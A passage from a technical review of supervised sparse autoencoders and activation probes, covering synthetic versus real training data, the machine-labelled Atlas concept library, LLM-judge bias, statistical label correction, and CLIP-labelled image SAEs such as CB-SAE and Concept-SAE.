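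Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how much worse probes perform when trained on generated data, using three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. A general prompt gave them only a definition and an example, while a detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The table shows the AUC of Gemma 3 27B probes trained on 590 generated examples, averaged over the four models that wrote them. The last column shows the AUC of the same kind of probe trained on data from the same sources as the test sets.

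| Concept | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Same source as the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.89 | 0.89 | at least 0.98 |
| Follows the instruction | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The size of the drop depends on the concept, and adding more examples does not remove it. When the training data consisted only of examples written for one test set, performance levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, while real examples from the same source reached 0.99 to 1.00. Having a language model write the prompts after seeing some real examples helped more, raising the score by up to 0.23.

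Tell-tale wording may not be the main cause, because Checkervarty tried filtering the generated conversations by their wording and shape, and it made no difference. Missing variety explains part of the problem. A probe trained on one kind of generated high-stakes conversation scored 0.98 on the other generated kinds, but the equivalent probe for following instructions scored 0.80. A probe trained on replies that refuse a harmless request, for example, may not detect a reply that ignores a newly supplied document. Someone generating data for such a concept has to think of each kind of failure in advance, which brings back some of the difficulty that generation was supposed to remove.

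One result does look like overfitting to the writer. With general prompts and Llama 3.3 70B as the writer, the instruction probe reached 0.78 with 80 examples but fell to 0.71 with 590. The test sets come from a different source than the generated training data, but they are also partly artificial, because some of their refusals come from templates and language models rewrote some of the other material.

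Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, gave GPT-4o mini between one and ten real spam emails and had it write more. They trained probes on the real and generated emails together and tested them on real email. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes were learning GPT-4o mini's style, and they found on reading the generated emails that some were very similar to each other.

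In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, adding just 32 real examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly, and the generated data remained useful even alongside 256 real examples. The same mixture might work for a reserved latent, but AlignSAE's tests can't show whether it does because they use only generated questions. SAEmnesia offers a little evidence for images. Its latents for nudity came from only two prompts, "naked man" and "naked woman", yet on a separate benchmark of prompts a nudity detector flagged 9 instances, compared with 18 for SAeUron.

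## The case for having language models label existing text

Generated examples can reveal a concept through their wording, and they vary only in ways that somebody thought to ask for. Because both problems come from the text rather than the labels, supporters of machine annotation have a language model label existing text.

Natural text shows each concept in the contexts where it normally occurs, including passing mentions and odd cases that nobody would put in a prompt. A large enough sample also contains rare concepts, and a language model can label far more text than people can. A concept that occurs in one passage in 100,000 should appear in about 440 of 44 million passages.

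The drawback is that concepts which usually occur together in the world also occur together in the data, which leads an SAE to merge them. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) describes machine labels for 95 million passages of educational web text. About 80% of the passages are labelled "informational", 84% are labelled "matter-of-fact", and 76% have both labels. But because the collection is so large, about 4 million passages are still labelled informational and not matter-of-fact. If the labels are right, these passages are the examples an SAE needs to tell the two concepts apart.

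### From passages to concepts

Monson's collection follows Atlas, an earlier project in which Monson and colleagues built their library of 33,732 concepts. Guide Labs, the company behind Atlas, gives the fuller account in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. One of the example passages summarizes a Mesopotamian myth in which the goddess Inanna prefers a farmer, Enkimdu, but her brother wants her to marry the god Dumuzi, and the two suitors argue over her.

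Guide Labs collected 6.6 million documents of web text, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. It split them at sentence boundaries into 44 million passages, with a target length of 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. Short passages matter because a document can change subject. One web page about Pokémon first explains the odds of finding a rare creature in a video game and then retells a fishing trip from the cartoon, and a label for the whole page would not separate the two.

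Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a language model with 24 billion parameters, then filled in a form for each passage. The form for web text has fields for the main topic, purpose, tone and minor details. The tags for the myth included "mesopotamian-mythology", "goddess-suitors" and "character-conflicts". Tags did not have to come from a fixed vocabulary, and Guide Labs accepted a lot of redundancy because later steps can merge synonyms but cannot recover a concept that the model never tagged. Guide Labs chose Mistral mainly for reliability. Other models it tried fell into repetitive loops or returned the wrong number of fields, and even 1% of malformed answers would spoil 440,000 passages. Mistral produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

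Many of those 14 million tags mean nearly the same thing. A smaller model converted each tag into a list of 768 numbers, so that tags with similar meanings had similar lists, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into 80,000 groups. Mistral then rated each group's coherence from 1 to 10 on three sets of ten tags, one from the group's centre, one from its edge and one chosen at random. A group was kept only if it scored at least 9 for the centre, 8 for the random tags and 7 for the edge. This removed 17,443 groups and left 62,557. One rejected group contains "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar", which have little in common except their spelling.

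Mistral read 50 to 100 tags from each remaining group and gave the group a name of up to six words and a one-sentence description. Many groups still overlapped, so Guide Labs merged those with very similar names and descriptions over two or three rounds. A language model then wrote a new name for each merged group.

Every passage then received the concepts its tags belonged to. For the myth, "mesopotamian-mythology" became "Ancient Mesopotamian studies" and "character-conflicts" became "Interpersonal disputes". The tag "goddess-suitors" became "Divine Feminine Figures", a looser fit because the passage is largely about two male suitors arguing. The mapping is fixed, so any passage with that tag gets that concept, whatever else it contains.

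Guide Labs wanted labels for far more text than this, so it trained a smaller annotator model on 2.3 million of the passages, chosen to include enough examples of rare concepts. The annotator turns a passage into a vector and compares it with one learned vector for each content concept. It labelled about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens. The company used these positive-only labels to train Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in concept layer closely related to a supervised SAE.

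### Where people come in

Atlas is semi-automatic only in a weak sense. Staff chose the source texts, designed the tagging forms and set the thresholds. They also wrote fixed lists for about 126 of the 33,732 labels: roughly 80 tones, 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups, and 8 categories relevant to AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). For these labels, the language model received a passage and the list, and picked the categories that applied. The other 99.6% of the labels came from the tags and clusters. People rated samples of the results, but Guide Labs doesn't describe anyone correcting the labels.

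The fixed lists are the part of the library most useful to an auditor who already has a concept in mind, because the auditor can add the concept and define it. In the rest of the library, the auditor has to search for a matching concept and accept the boundaries set by clustering. This is easier than searching an unsupervised SAE because the concepts already have names and labelled passages, but there may be no match.

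### The judge's scores

To check the labels, Guide Labs had a language model rate how strongly each tag or concept was present in its passage, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text).

| What the judge rated | Pairs rated | Average score | Passages averaging at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 | 99.9% |
| Concepts inherited from tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 | 99.7% |
| Concepts predicted by the annotator | 4.9 million | 2.94 | 95.5% |

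The pass mark is 2, which the judge's instructions define as a weak or tangential connection. The average prediction scores just below 3, which means "moderately present". Guide Labs defends the low mark by saying that minor tags are meant to catch small details. This makes sense for building a library, where a few unnecessary candidates do little harm, but less sense for training a latent, because a yes-or-no label gives a passing mention the same value as a central theme.

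Averaging scores over a passage also hides failures. If the annotator predicts five concepts that score 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the passage passes with an average of 2, although three of its five labels are wrong.

The predictions matter most because they are the labels on the 1.5 trillion tokens. Monson and colleagues had earlier reported that most of their scores fell between 3.5 and 4.3, but on passages the annotator had trained on. The average of 2.94 comes from about 597,000 passages held out of training. Guide Labs thinks the drop may come from training on positive-only labels and from its limit on predictions per passage. When each concept counts equally, the scores centre higher, near 3.3, which suggests that the concepts predicted most often are among the less accurate ones.

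The follow-up collection may have the opposite problem. Its documentation, *FineWeb Atlas*, warns of noise "especially in rarer concepts". The collection's passages average only about 107 tokens but 14.7 labels, nearly half of them for tone. Monson kept the pass mark at 2.

### Testing the names on people

A language model can also write a fluent name for a meaningless cluster, and another model may approve it. Guide Labs therefore ran a study with people. For each of 100 concepts, spread across subjects, it listed the words most typical of the passages with that label. The measure is called lift:

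$$\mathrm{lift}(w,c)=\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

If "hepatitis" appears in 80% of the passages labelled with a concept but in only 0.01% of all passages, its lift for that concept is 8,000.

In phase one, nine annotators saw only these word lists. They named each list and rated how clearly it formed a recognizable concept. They recognized a concept in 55% of the 303 responses (a rating of 4 or 5), rated the list borderline in 27%, and called it incoherent or noisy in 17%. These ratings are low for concepts that had passed a filter requiring 9 out of 10 at the centre of each cluster. Mistral may have rated coherence too generously, though it rated tags, whereas the annotators saw words from the passages. The later merging may also have made some concepts vaguer.

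In phase two, eight annotators rated how well several names fitted the word list for each of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator, in phase one | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

In direct comparisons, the Atlas name beat a human one with a probability of 62%, even though the human names came from the same word lists that the raters used, while Mistral had worked from tags. However, some of the concepts were technical, and the annotators may have lacked the expertise to name them well. The comparison also covered only 34 concepts, or 0.1% of the library.

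### Names, labels and omissions

Anyone training on these labels needs to know whether each concept's name fits its cluster, whether each label fits its passage, and whether any passages are missing labels. The human study mostly covers the names, and the evidence on those is fairly good.

A concept can have a good name even when many of its labels are wrong. If half the passages labelled with the hepatitis concept were replaced by random ones, the lift of "hepatitis" would fall from 8,000 to about 4,000, which would still put it at or near the top of the list. Annotators would still recognize the concept and approve its name.

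The evidence that the labels fit the passages comes from the judge's scores and a small human check. People rated the tags and the inherited concepts on samples of 50 passages, and their ratings were about 0.4 points higher than the judge's. Guide Labs concludes that the judge is, if anything, too strict. It reports no such comparison for the annotator's predictions, which had the lowest scores.

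None of these checks measures omissions, because the judge rated only labels that a passage already had. An annotator that gave each passage only its most obvious label would probably score higher than the one in Atlas. Guide Labs prefers the judge to standard measures such as precision and recall because an unlabelled concept may be present, so a correct prediction can count as a false alarm. That is a good reason to distrust precision, but it does not apply to recall, which is the share of known labels that the annotator finds. Recall would still leave out every concept that Mistral failed to tag, and people would have to read passages to find those.

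### One model as tagger and judge

Mistral wrote the tags, rated the coherence of the clusters, named them, and then acted as the judge. If it mistakes sarcastic praise for sincere praise, it will tag the passage "admiration", and when it judges that tag, it will probably misread the passage the same way and give a high score.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this kind of inflation when language models graded other models' answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's provider or family.

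*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested a format closer to the one in Atlas, where the judge decides whether a text meets a stated criterion. It used criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a reply avoids commas or code passes a test. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had produced it themselves. On the instruction-following tests, however, the bias was statistically significant for only two of the twelve judges. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference among eight models both with and without a written scoring guide.

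*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes part of the apparent self-preference to judges' uncertainty rather than to favouring their own work. The distinction hardly matters for Atlas. If the same model tags and judges, it will tend to do poorly on the same passages in both roles, so the judge will miss errors even if it doesn't favour its own work.

The human ratings favour Atlas here, since people rated more generously than Mistral did. But if an error affects one passage in 100, a sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of not including it.

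A different judge would have helped, though less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

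$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. By the same formula, two judges would be equivalent to about 1.44. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected from independent judges. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

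### Accuracy and bias

Shared errors matter less if language models make few errors. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites studies in which language models matched or beat crowd workers on fairly objective tasks, such as finding names in a text. It also notes that models have more difficulty as the number of categories grows. Atlas avoids this difficulty at the tagging stage because Mistral writes its own tags instead of choosing among 33,732 concepts.

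Subjective concepts are harder for language models to label. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six annotation tasks and found that some avoided harmful labels while others applied them too often. All three described strong political positions as more neutral than they were. Someone who wants a latent for hostility or political bias would therefore need to know in which direction the chosen annotator tends to err.

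Biases like these can distort a study's conclusions more than an accuracy score suggests. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 annotation tasks from published social science and had 18 models repeat the labelling. They used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about half the time. The error rate was as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology.

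On one task, even labels with an F1 score of 0.96 gave wrong conclusions 16% of the time. For several models and tasks, the results were worse than if the same number of errors had fallen at random. Suppose a model mislabels 5% of the sentences in a comparison of two parties' manifestos. If the errors are spread evenly over both parties, the comparison changes little, but if they all fall in one party's manifestos, they can create a difference or hide one. Consistent errors are also a problem when training a latent, because they become part of what the latent detects, whereas scattered errors tend to cancel out.

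Baumann and colleagues also found that agreement among human annotators did not predict which tasks would go wrong, so human agreement on a concept doesn't show that it is safe to automate. Today's best models are much stronger than the ones they tested, but the tagger in Atlas is not one of today's best. Gemma 3 27B, which is close to the tagger in size, led to wrong conclusions 33% of the time.

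### Correcting labels with a hand-checked sample

People can correct for a model's bias without relabelling everything, as long as they check a random sample. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains the standard method, prediction-powered inference. Suppose a model marks 8% of a large collection as toxic. In a random sample of 1,000 passages, the model marks 90 and people mark 60, so the model's rate in the sample is 3 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate for the collection is $8\%-3\%=5\%$.

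The human labels alone would have given 6%. The corrected figure is lower because the model's labels show that the sample happened to contain more toxic passages than usual. It is also more precise if people and the model mostly agree. If people rejected 31 of the model's 90 labels and added one of their own, the standard error would be about 0.56 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for the human labels alone.

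This corrects a total, but an SAE trains on individual passages. Design-based supervised learning comes closer to what it needs, by giving each passage a corrected value:

$$\tilde y = g+\frac{R}{\pi}\,(y-g).$$

Here $g$ is a prediction based on the machine label, $\pi$ is the chance that a person checks the passage, $R$ is 1 if someone does and 0 if not, and $y$ is the person's label. Take passages with $g=0.8$ and $\pi=0.1$ that do not contain the concept, so $y=0$. The nine in ten that nobody checks keep the value 0.8, and the others get $0.8-0.8/0.1=-7.2$. The average is $0.9\times0.8-0.1\times7.2=0$, which matches the true label.

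A corrected value such as −7.2 makes no sense as a label for one passage, but *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) shows that such values give valid results in any estimating equation where the label enters linearly, including the one for logistic regression. SCAR's label term has the same form, so in principle the corrected values could train a reserved latent. The training would be noisy because a few checked passages would have a very large effect on the weights. Chew and Williams also tested regressions, not SAEs.

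They focus mainly on human checkers who make mistakes. An expert reviews some of the checkers' labels. The method uses these reviews to correct the checkers' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the machine labels. In experiments on artificial data and on comments from Wikipedia discussions, this reduced the error of the final estimates by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. The method works only if every checked passage has a known chance of expert review, including passages on which the checkers agree.

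Baumann and colleagues found that one correction method brought false discoveries down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrected analyses missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than analyses that simply mixed human and machine labels. With 1,000 human labels and no machine labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong, which was better on average than any method that used machine labels.

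The design of the checking can make it more efficient. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses the machine labels to choose which passages people should read, and its results stay valid even if people stop once the estimate is precise enough. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that it helps to keep the model's probabilities instead of only its final answers. The published procedure for Atlas saves a list of concepts for each passage without probabilities, but it also stores the annotator's vector for every passage, so it should be possible to recompute the scores.

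A basic check of Atlas's labels would be affordable. At the 17 cents per judgement that Rahman and colleagues paid crowd workers, checking 100 labelled passages for each of 20 concepts would take 2,000 judgements and cost about $340. This would show what share of each concept's labels are wrong, to within about 10 percentage points. Checking all 33,732 concepts the same way would take about 3.4 million judgements and cost roughly $570,000.

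Omissions take much more work to find because, as with a keyword filter, the missed cases of a rare concept are scattered among a huge number of passages that lack it. Starting with the passages that scored just below the annotator's threshold should be quicker, but it would miss cases the annotator scored near zero.

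## Labels from vision-language models for image features

For images, a researcher can skip the tags and clusters that Atlas needs for text, because CLIP can score a picture against any concept name. CLIP is a vision-language model, one that connects images with words. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training on captioned pictures brings each picture's vector close to the vector of its own caption. To score picture $x$ for concept $c$, the researcher encodes the picture and the name and multiplies the two vectors:

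$$s(x,c)=E_{image}(x)\cdot E_{text}(c).$$

CLIP embeds each image and each concept name once, and the dot product of their embeddings gives a score for each pair. A list of 4,729 concepts and the roughly 1.3 million images in ImageNet give about 6 billion scores. Every image has a score for every concept, whereas Atlas has only positive labels and leaves the other entries unknown. But the scores only rank images by how well they match a name. No fixed score separates "present" from "absent", and a low score can mean either that the concept is missing or that CLIP doesn't recognize it.

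### Which latents are worth keeping

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to find the weak latents in an ordinary SAE and to train new ones. They call the result CB-SAE. Their main SAE had 65,536 latents and was trained on the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures.

They gave each latent two scores. The interpretability score comes from an existing tool, CLIP-Dissect. It records how strongly the latent fires on each picture in a large collection and compares these activations with CLIP's scores for each concept name on the same pictures. The latent is given the best-matching name, and its interpretability score is how closely that name matches.

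To measure steerability, the researchers held the latent at a high value while they showed LLaVA a blank white image and asked what was in it, in one word. The score is the similarity in meaning between LLaVA's answer and the latent's name. LLaVA answered "bathroom" for a latent named "bathroom", but "truth" for one named "race".

Only 19% of the latents scored above average on both measures, though this rises to 29% if the steerability threshold is the average for CLIP's own neurons. About 39% of latents were above average for interpretability and 44% for steerability. If the two were unrelated, 17% would be above average on both, which is close to the 19% observed. A latent's interpretability is therefore a very weak guide to whether it can steer the model.

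Kulkarni and colleagues also counted how many concepts from five lists CLIP-Dissect had assigned to at least one latent.

| Concept list | Concepts | Found | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,197 | 1,153 | 44 (4%) |
| VLG-CBM (ImageNet concepts) | 4,729 | 3,445 | 1,284 (27%) |
| DECIDER (ImageNet concepts) | 7,827 | 4,333 | 3,494 (45%) |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 1,857 | 1,143 (38%) |
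| Common English words | 20,000 | 5,596 | 14,404 (72%) |

The SAE was trained on ImageNet but still lacked 27% to 45% of the concepts on the two ImageNet lists. These figures could be too low or too high. CLIP-Dissect gives every latent its best available name, however poor the match, which inflates coverage. With Broden, there are about 55 latents for each name. But if two names mean nearly the same thing, CLIP-Dissect may assign one of them to all the relevant latents, and the other is then counted as missing.

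### Adding the missing concepts

To build CB-SAE, Kulkarni and colleagues added each latent's two scores, kept the 30,000 latents with the highest totals and deleted the rest. Deletion harms reconstruction, and latents that were weak on both measures contributed about four times as much to reconstruction, on average, as latents that were strong on both.

The user then supplies a list of concepts, and any concept that no remaining latent represents gets its own supervised latent. With the VLG-CBM list, this added about 2,170 latents, more than the 1,284 concepts missing at the start, presumably because pruning had removed the only latents for some of the other concepts.

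The old latents stay fixed while the new ones train on three objectives in turn:

1. The new latents and the old ones together should reconstruct the activation.
2. Each new latent should follow CLIP's scores for its concept. This objective changes only the encoder.
3. When the reconstruction goes back through the encoder, the concept scores that come out should still match CLIP's. This objective changes only the decoder, and is meant to make the latents better at steering.

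The second and third objectives use the same loss:

$$L=-\sum_k \frac{c_k^3\cdot \hat y_k^3}{\|c_k^3\|\,\|\hat y_k^3\|}.$$

Here $c_k$ is the vector of latent $k$'s values on a batch of images, and $\hat y_k$ is the vector of CLIP's scores for that latent's concept on the same images. Both are normalized. Each entry is then cubed, so an entry twice as large as another becomes eight times as large, and the images that best match the concept dominate the loss. CLIP's scores don't need to be converted to yes-or-no labels.

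Kulkarni and colleagues tested CB-SAE on two versions of LLaVA and on UnCLIP, which generates a new image from an existing one. Each cell gives the ordinary SAE's score, then CB-SAE's. The monosemanticity score measures the similarity among the images that activate a latent. The two steerability columns differ in whether the other latents are off or keep the values they take on a white image.

| Model | CLIP-Dissect | Monosemanticity | Steering, others off | Steering, white image |
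|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.154 → 0.244 | 0.517 → 0.556 | 0.198 → 0.261 | 0.203 → 0.250 |
| LLaVA-MORE | 0.194 → 0.291 | 0.553 → 0.598 | 0.179 → 0.192 | 0.177 → 0.189 |
| UnCLIP | 0.058 → 0.092 | 0.540 → 0.594 | 0.642 → 0.659 | 0.654 → 0.664 |

They report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. The interpretability figure averages gains of 50% or more on CLIP-Dissect with gains of 8% to 10% on monosemanticity. The steerability figure looks too high because it relies on a 14% gain for LLaVA-MORE. The scores in the table give a gain of 7%, which would lower the overall average to about 12%.

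### How much the supervised latents contributed

Deleting the lowest-scoring latents raises the average score even if the remaining latents stay the same. Kulkarni and colleagues scored each group of latents separately for LLaVA-1.5, which shows how much of the gain came from the deletion.

| Latents | CLIP-Dissect | Steering, others off | Steering, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, all | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
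| Deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Supervised | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| CB-SAE, all | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

Pruning alone raised the CLIP-Dissect score from 0.154 to 0.238, and adding the supervised latents raised it by only another 0.006. The supervised latents also slightly lowered average steerability. They mainly help by representing concepts that no kept latent did. They steer better than the average latent in the original SAE, though not reliably. The supervised latent for "mansion" made LLaVA answer "mansion", but the one for "canine" made it answer "computer".

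In the ablations, leaving out the third objective reduced steerability by about 3%. Pruning by interpretability alone gave a steering score of 0.216 with the other latents off, compared with 0.261 when pruning used both scores. Pruning by steerability alone reduced the CLIP-Dissect score to 0.167. A version with only supervised latents scored higher on CLIP-Dissect (0.308) but lower on steering (0.238). CB-SAE also improved on two other types of SAE.

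CLIP classified ImageNet pictures almost as accurately from CB-SAE's reconstructions (73.8%) as from the ordinary SAE's (74.1%). But how well a concept steered LLaVA was barely correlated with how well it steered UnCLIP (0.06 across 1,329 shared concepts).

### Concept-SAE: what is in the picture, and where

CLIP's score applies to a whole picture, so a latent trained on it could respond to the background. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a label for location. A vision-language model labels a concept as present or absent in the picture, and a segmentation model marks the region it occupies. If the concept is labelled absent, the marked region is erased.

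A supervised unit for each concept then learns to predict both labels from the activations of the model under study. Its loss is

$$L=\|S-s\|^2+\|M-m\|^2+0.1\,\|W\|_1,$$

where $s$ and $m$ are the predicted presence scores and regions, $S$ and $M$ are the labels, and the last term keeps the weights $W$ sparse. A second network learns to reconstruct the activations from these predictions. Finally, 36 free units train without labels on whatever the concepts failed to reconstruct. AlignSAE works in the opposite order, with an unsupervised phase first. Concept-SAE is also further from a standard SAE than CB-SAE is, because each supervised unit produces a map as well as a number.

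Ding and colleagues tested two image classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, on ImageNet and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. On CelebA, the classifiers predicted gender and the supervised concepts were all facial, so the supervised units should reconstruct the face better than the background. In three early layers of the ResNet, the reconstruction error was 1.4 to 1.5 times as large on the background as on the face. For an older method that trains only on presence labels, the ratio was about 1, so the location labels helped.

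The concept scores also helped to detect adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Ding and colleagues flagged these images using the entropy of the scores, a measure of how spread out they are. The AUC was between 0.87 and 0.97, higher than that of six existing detectors in all four combinations of model and dataset. However, they tested only one simple attack, and its effect on entropy varied by layer. In the transformer's first layers on ImageNet, the attack lowered entropy instead of raising it.

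In another test, they edited the scores of misclassified portraits. Raising "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 corrected the output for men whom the classifier had labelled as women, and lowering them to 0 corrected the opposite mistake. This shows that the units can influence the output, but the person editing must already know the right answer.

The last experiment tested which layers are vulnerable to attack. Layers whose concept scores changed most under attack generally gained most from retraining on adversarial images. For the transformer on CelebA, retraining the layer with the largest change raised accuracy on attacked images from 70% to 87%, while retraining the layer with the smallest change raised it to 74%.

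None of these experiments measures whether the labels were right. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels could impose a mistaken interpretation on the model. They also say the method suits objects better than textures or abstract concepts, which are hard to outline.

### Concepts that the labelling model recognizes poorly

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared machine labels with reference labels on three image datasets. They studied concept bottleneck models, but CB-SAE and Concept-SAE use the same kind of labels. Each cell gives average precision, then recall.

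| Labelling model | Rendered 3D shapes | CelebA faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The worst results were for the simplest concepts, such as the colour and shape of a rendered object. The word "red" must have appeared many times in the labelling models' training data, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures were too unlike the pictures in that data. A user therefore can't tell from a concept's name whether the labels will be good. The models were small, and larger ones may do better.

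Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, then tried adding a few expert labels. Their method uses 340 labelled images and estimates the concepts in any other image from the labelled images near it in CLIP's representation. On one dataset, of skin lesions, the concepts were seven lesion types. Three methods that relied on vision-language models alone had AUCs of 0.57, 0.56 and 0.50 on it, little or no better than guessing. Their method, which used the expert labels, had an AUC of 0.88.

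CLIP's image encoder had evidently captured differences between the lesions, but CLIP could not match those differences to the lesions' names. CB-SAE trains its latents on CLIP's matches between images and names, so a supervised latent for a type of lesion would learn CLIP's poor scores even if the activations contained enough information for good ones. A few hundred expert labels could probably prevent this, but nobody has tried them with CB-SAE. SAEmnesia avoids the problem for generated pictures by taking its labels from the prompts.

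### CLIP as labeller and judge

In CB-SAE, a small CLIP model supplies the training scores, and a larger one evaluates the result through CLIP-Dissect. As with Atlas, the evaluating model may make the same mistakes as the labelling model. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how accurately CLIP-Dissect names latents. Discover-then-name methods that choose names with CLIP also depend on how accurate those names are.

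In repeat evaluations with seven judges from the CLIP family and similar models, CB-SAE scored 51% to 58% higher than the ordinary SAE every time. The gain therefore doesn't depend on one particular judge, but all seven were trained to match images to text and may share weaknesses. Most of the gain came from pruning, so the test also provides little evidence about the supervised latents.

The monosemanticity score doesn't use concept names, but it may not be a reliable independent check. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that standard interpretability measures for image SAEs, including this one, didn't agree with each other or with a score they had validated in a user study. The steering test on UnCLIP also avoids names because it compares the generated image with the images that most activate the latent. CB-SAE's gains on this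 test were only 1.5% to 2.6%.

### Testing whether a name fits

*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) adapts the naming test for text latents to images. GPT-4.1 proposes a name for a latent from pictures that activate it and pictures that don't, then classifies up to 200 new pictures by whether they fit that name. Half of the new pictures activate the latent, so guessing would give an F1 of about 50%.

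Meissen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label image features in computer-generated faces, tissue slides from cancer patients and satellite images. Showing GPT-4.1 more pictures always helped, but the pictures that activated a latent most strongly were not always the best examples. For instance, a latent for pale staining might fire most strongly on empty slides.

They also generated contrasting pictures. If $v$ is the latent's direction and $a(z)$ its activation on an image with representation $z$, the representation

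$$z^*=z+\frac{v}{\|v\|^2}\,\big(a^*-a(z)\big)$$

has the activation $a^*$ and is otherwise unchanged. An image generator turns a high and a low version into a pair of pictures that should differ only in the concept. The table gives the average F1 for names based on different contrasting pictures, including a test in which a smaller model, Qwen3-VL, proposed the names.

| Contrasting pictures | Faces | Faces, named by Qwen3-VL | Tissue | Satellite |
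|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 52.9% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random | 65.9% | 66.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Similar real pictures | 59.7% | 59.0% | 63.4% | 61.8% |
| Generated | 67.2% | 64.7% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Generated pictures slightly improved GPT-4.1's names for latents on face images, but not Qwen3-VL's, and they made the names worse for tissue and satellite images. Meissen and colleagues point out that a generator can remove someone's glasses without changing the face, but it is unclear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. Even on faces, 281 of the 512 latents scored below 75% with both random and generated pictures.

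A high score doesn't guarantee the right name either. Suppose a latent detects tennis rackets with an F1 of 0.95 but is named "tennis court". If 90% of pictures with a racket show a court and 90% of those with a court show a racket, the wrong name would score about $0.9\times0.95\approx0.86$, assuming the latent's errors are unrelated to whether a court is visible. A less accurate latent with the correct name could get the same score. Edited image pairs like those of Klotz and colleagues could distinguish the two cases, because an edit can remove the racket and leave the court in place.

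## Whether training can cope with few, missing or wrong labels

Hand labels are scarce, tags leave most concepts unmarked, and language models and CLIP get some labels wrong. How much these problems harm a supervised latent depends partly on how common its concept is.

### Rare concepts and false alarms

Suppose a concept occurs in 0.1% of passages, and an annotator catches 95% of the cases but wrongly flags 1% of the other passages. In a million passages, 1,000 contain the concept and the annotator finds 950 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 passages without the concept. The share of its positive labels that are right is

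$$\frac{950}{950+9{,}990}\approx 8.7\%.$$

A latent trained on 200 of these positive labels would have about 17 real examples to learn from. For a concept that occurs in 10% of passages, 91% of the same annotator's positive labels would be correct.

One remedy for wrong labels is to keep a label only if a second, equally good annotator agrees. If the two annotators' errors were independent, 90% of the remaining labels would be right. But if their errors were correlated at 0.391, as Kohli measured between language model judges on another task, only about 19% would be.

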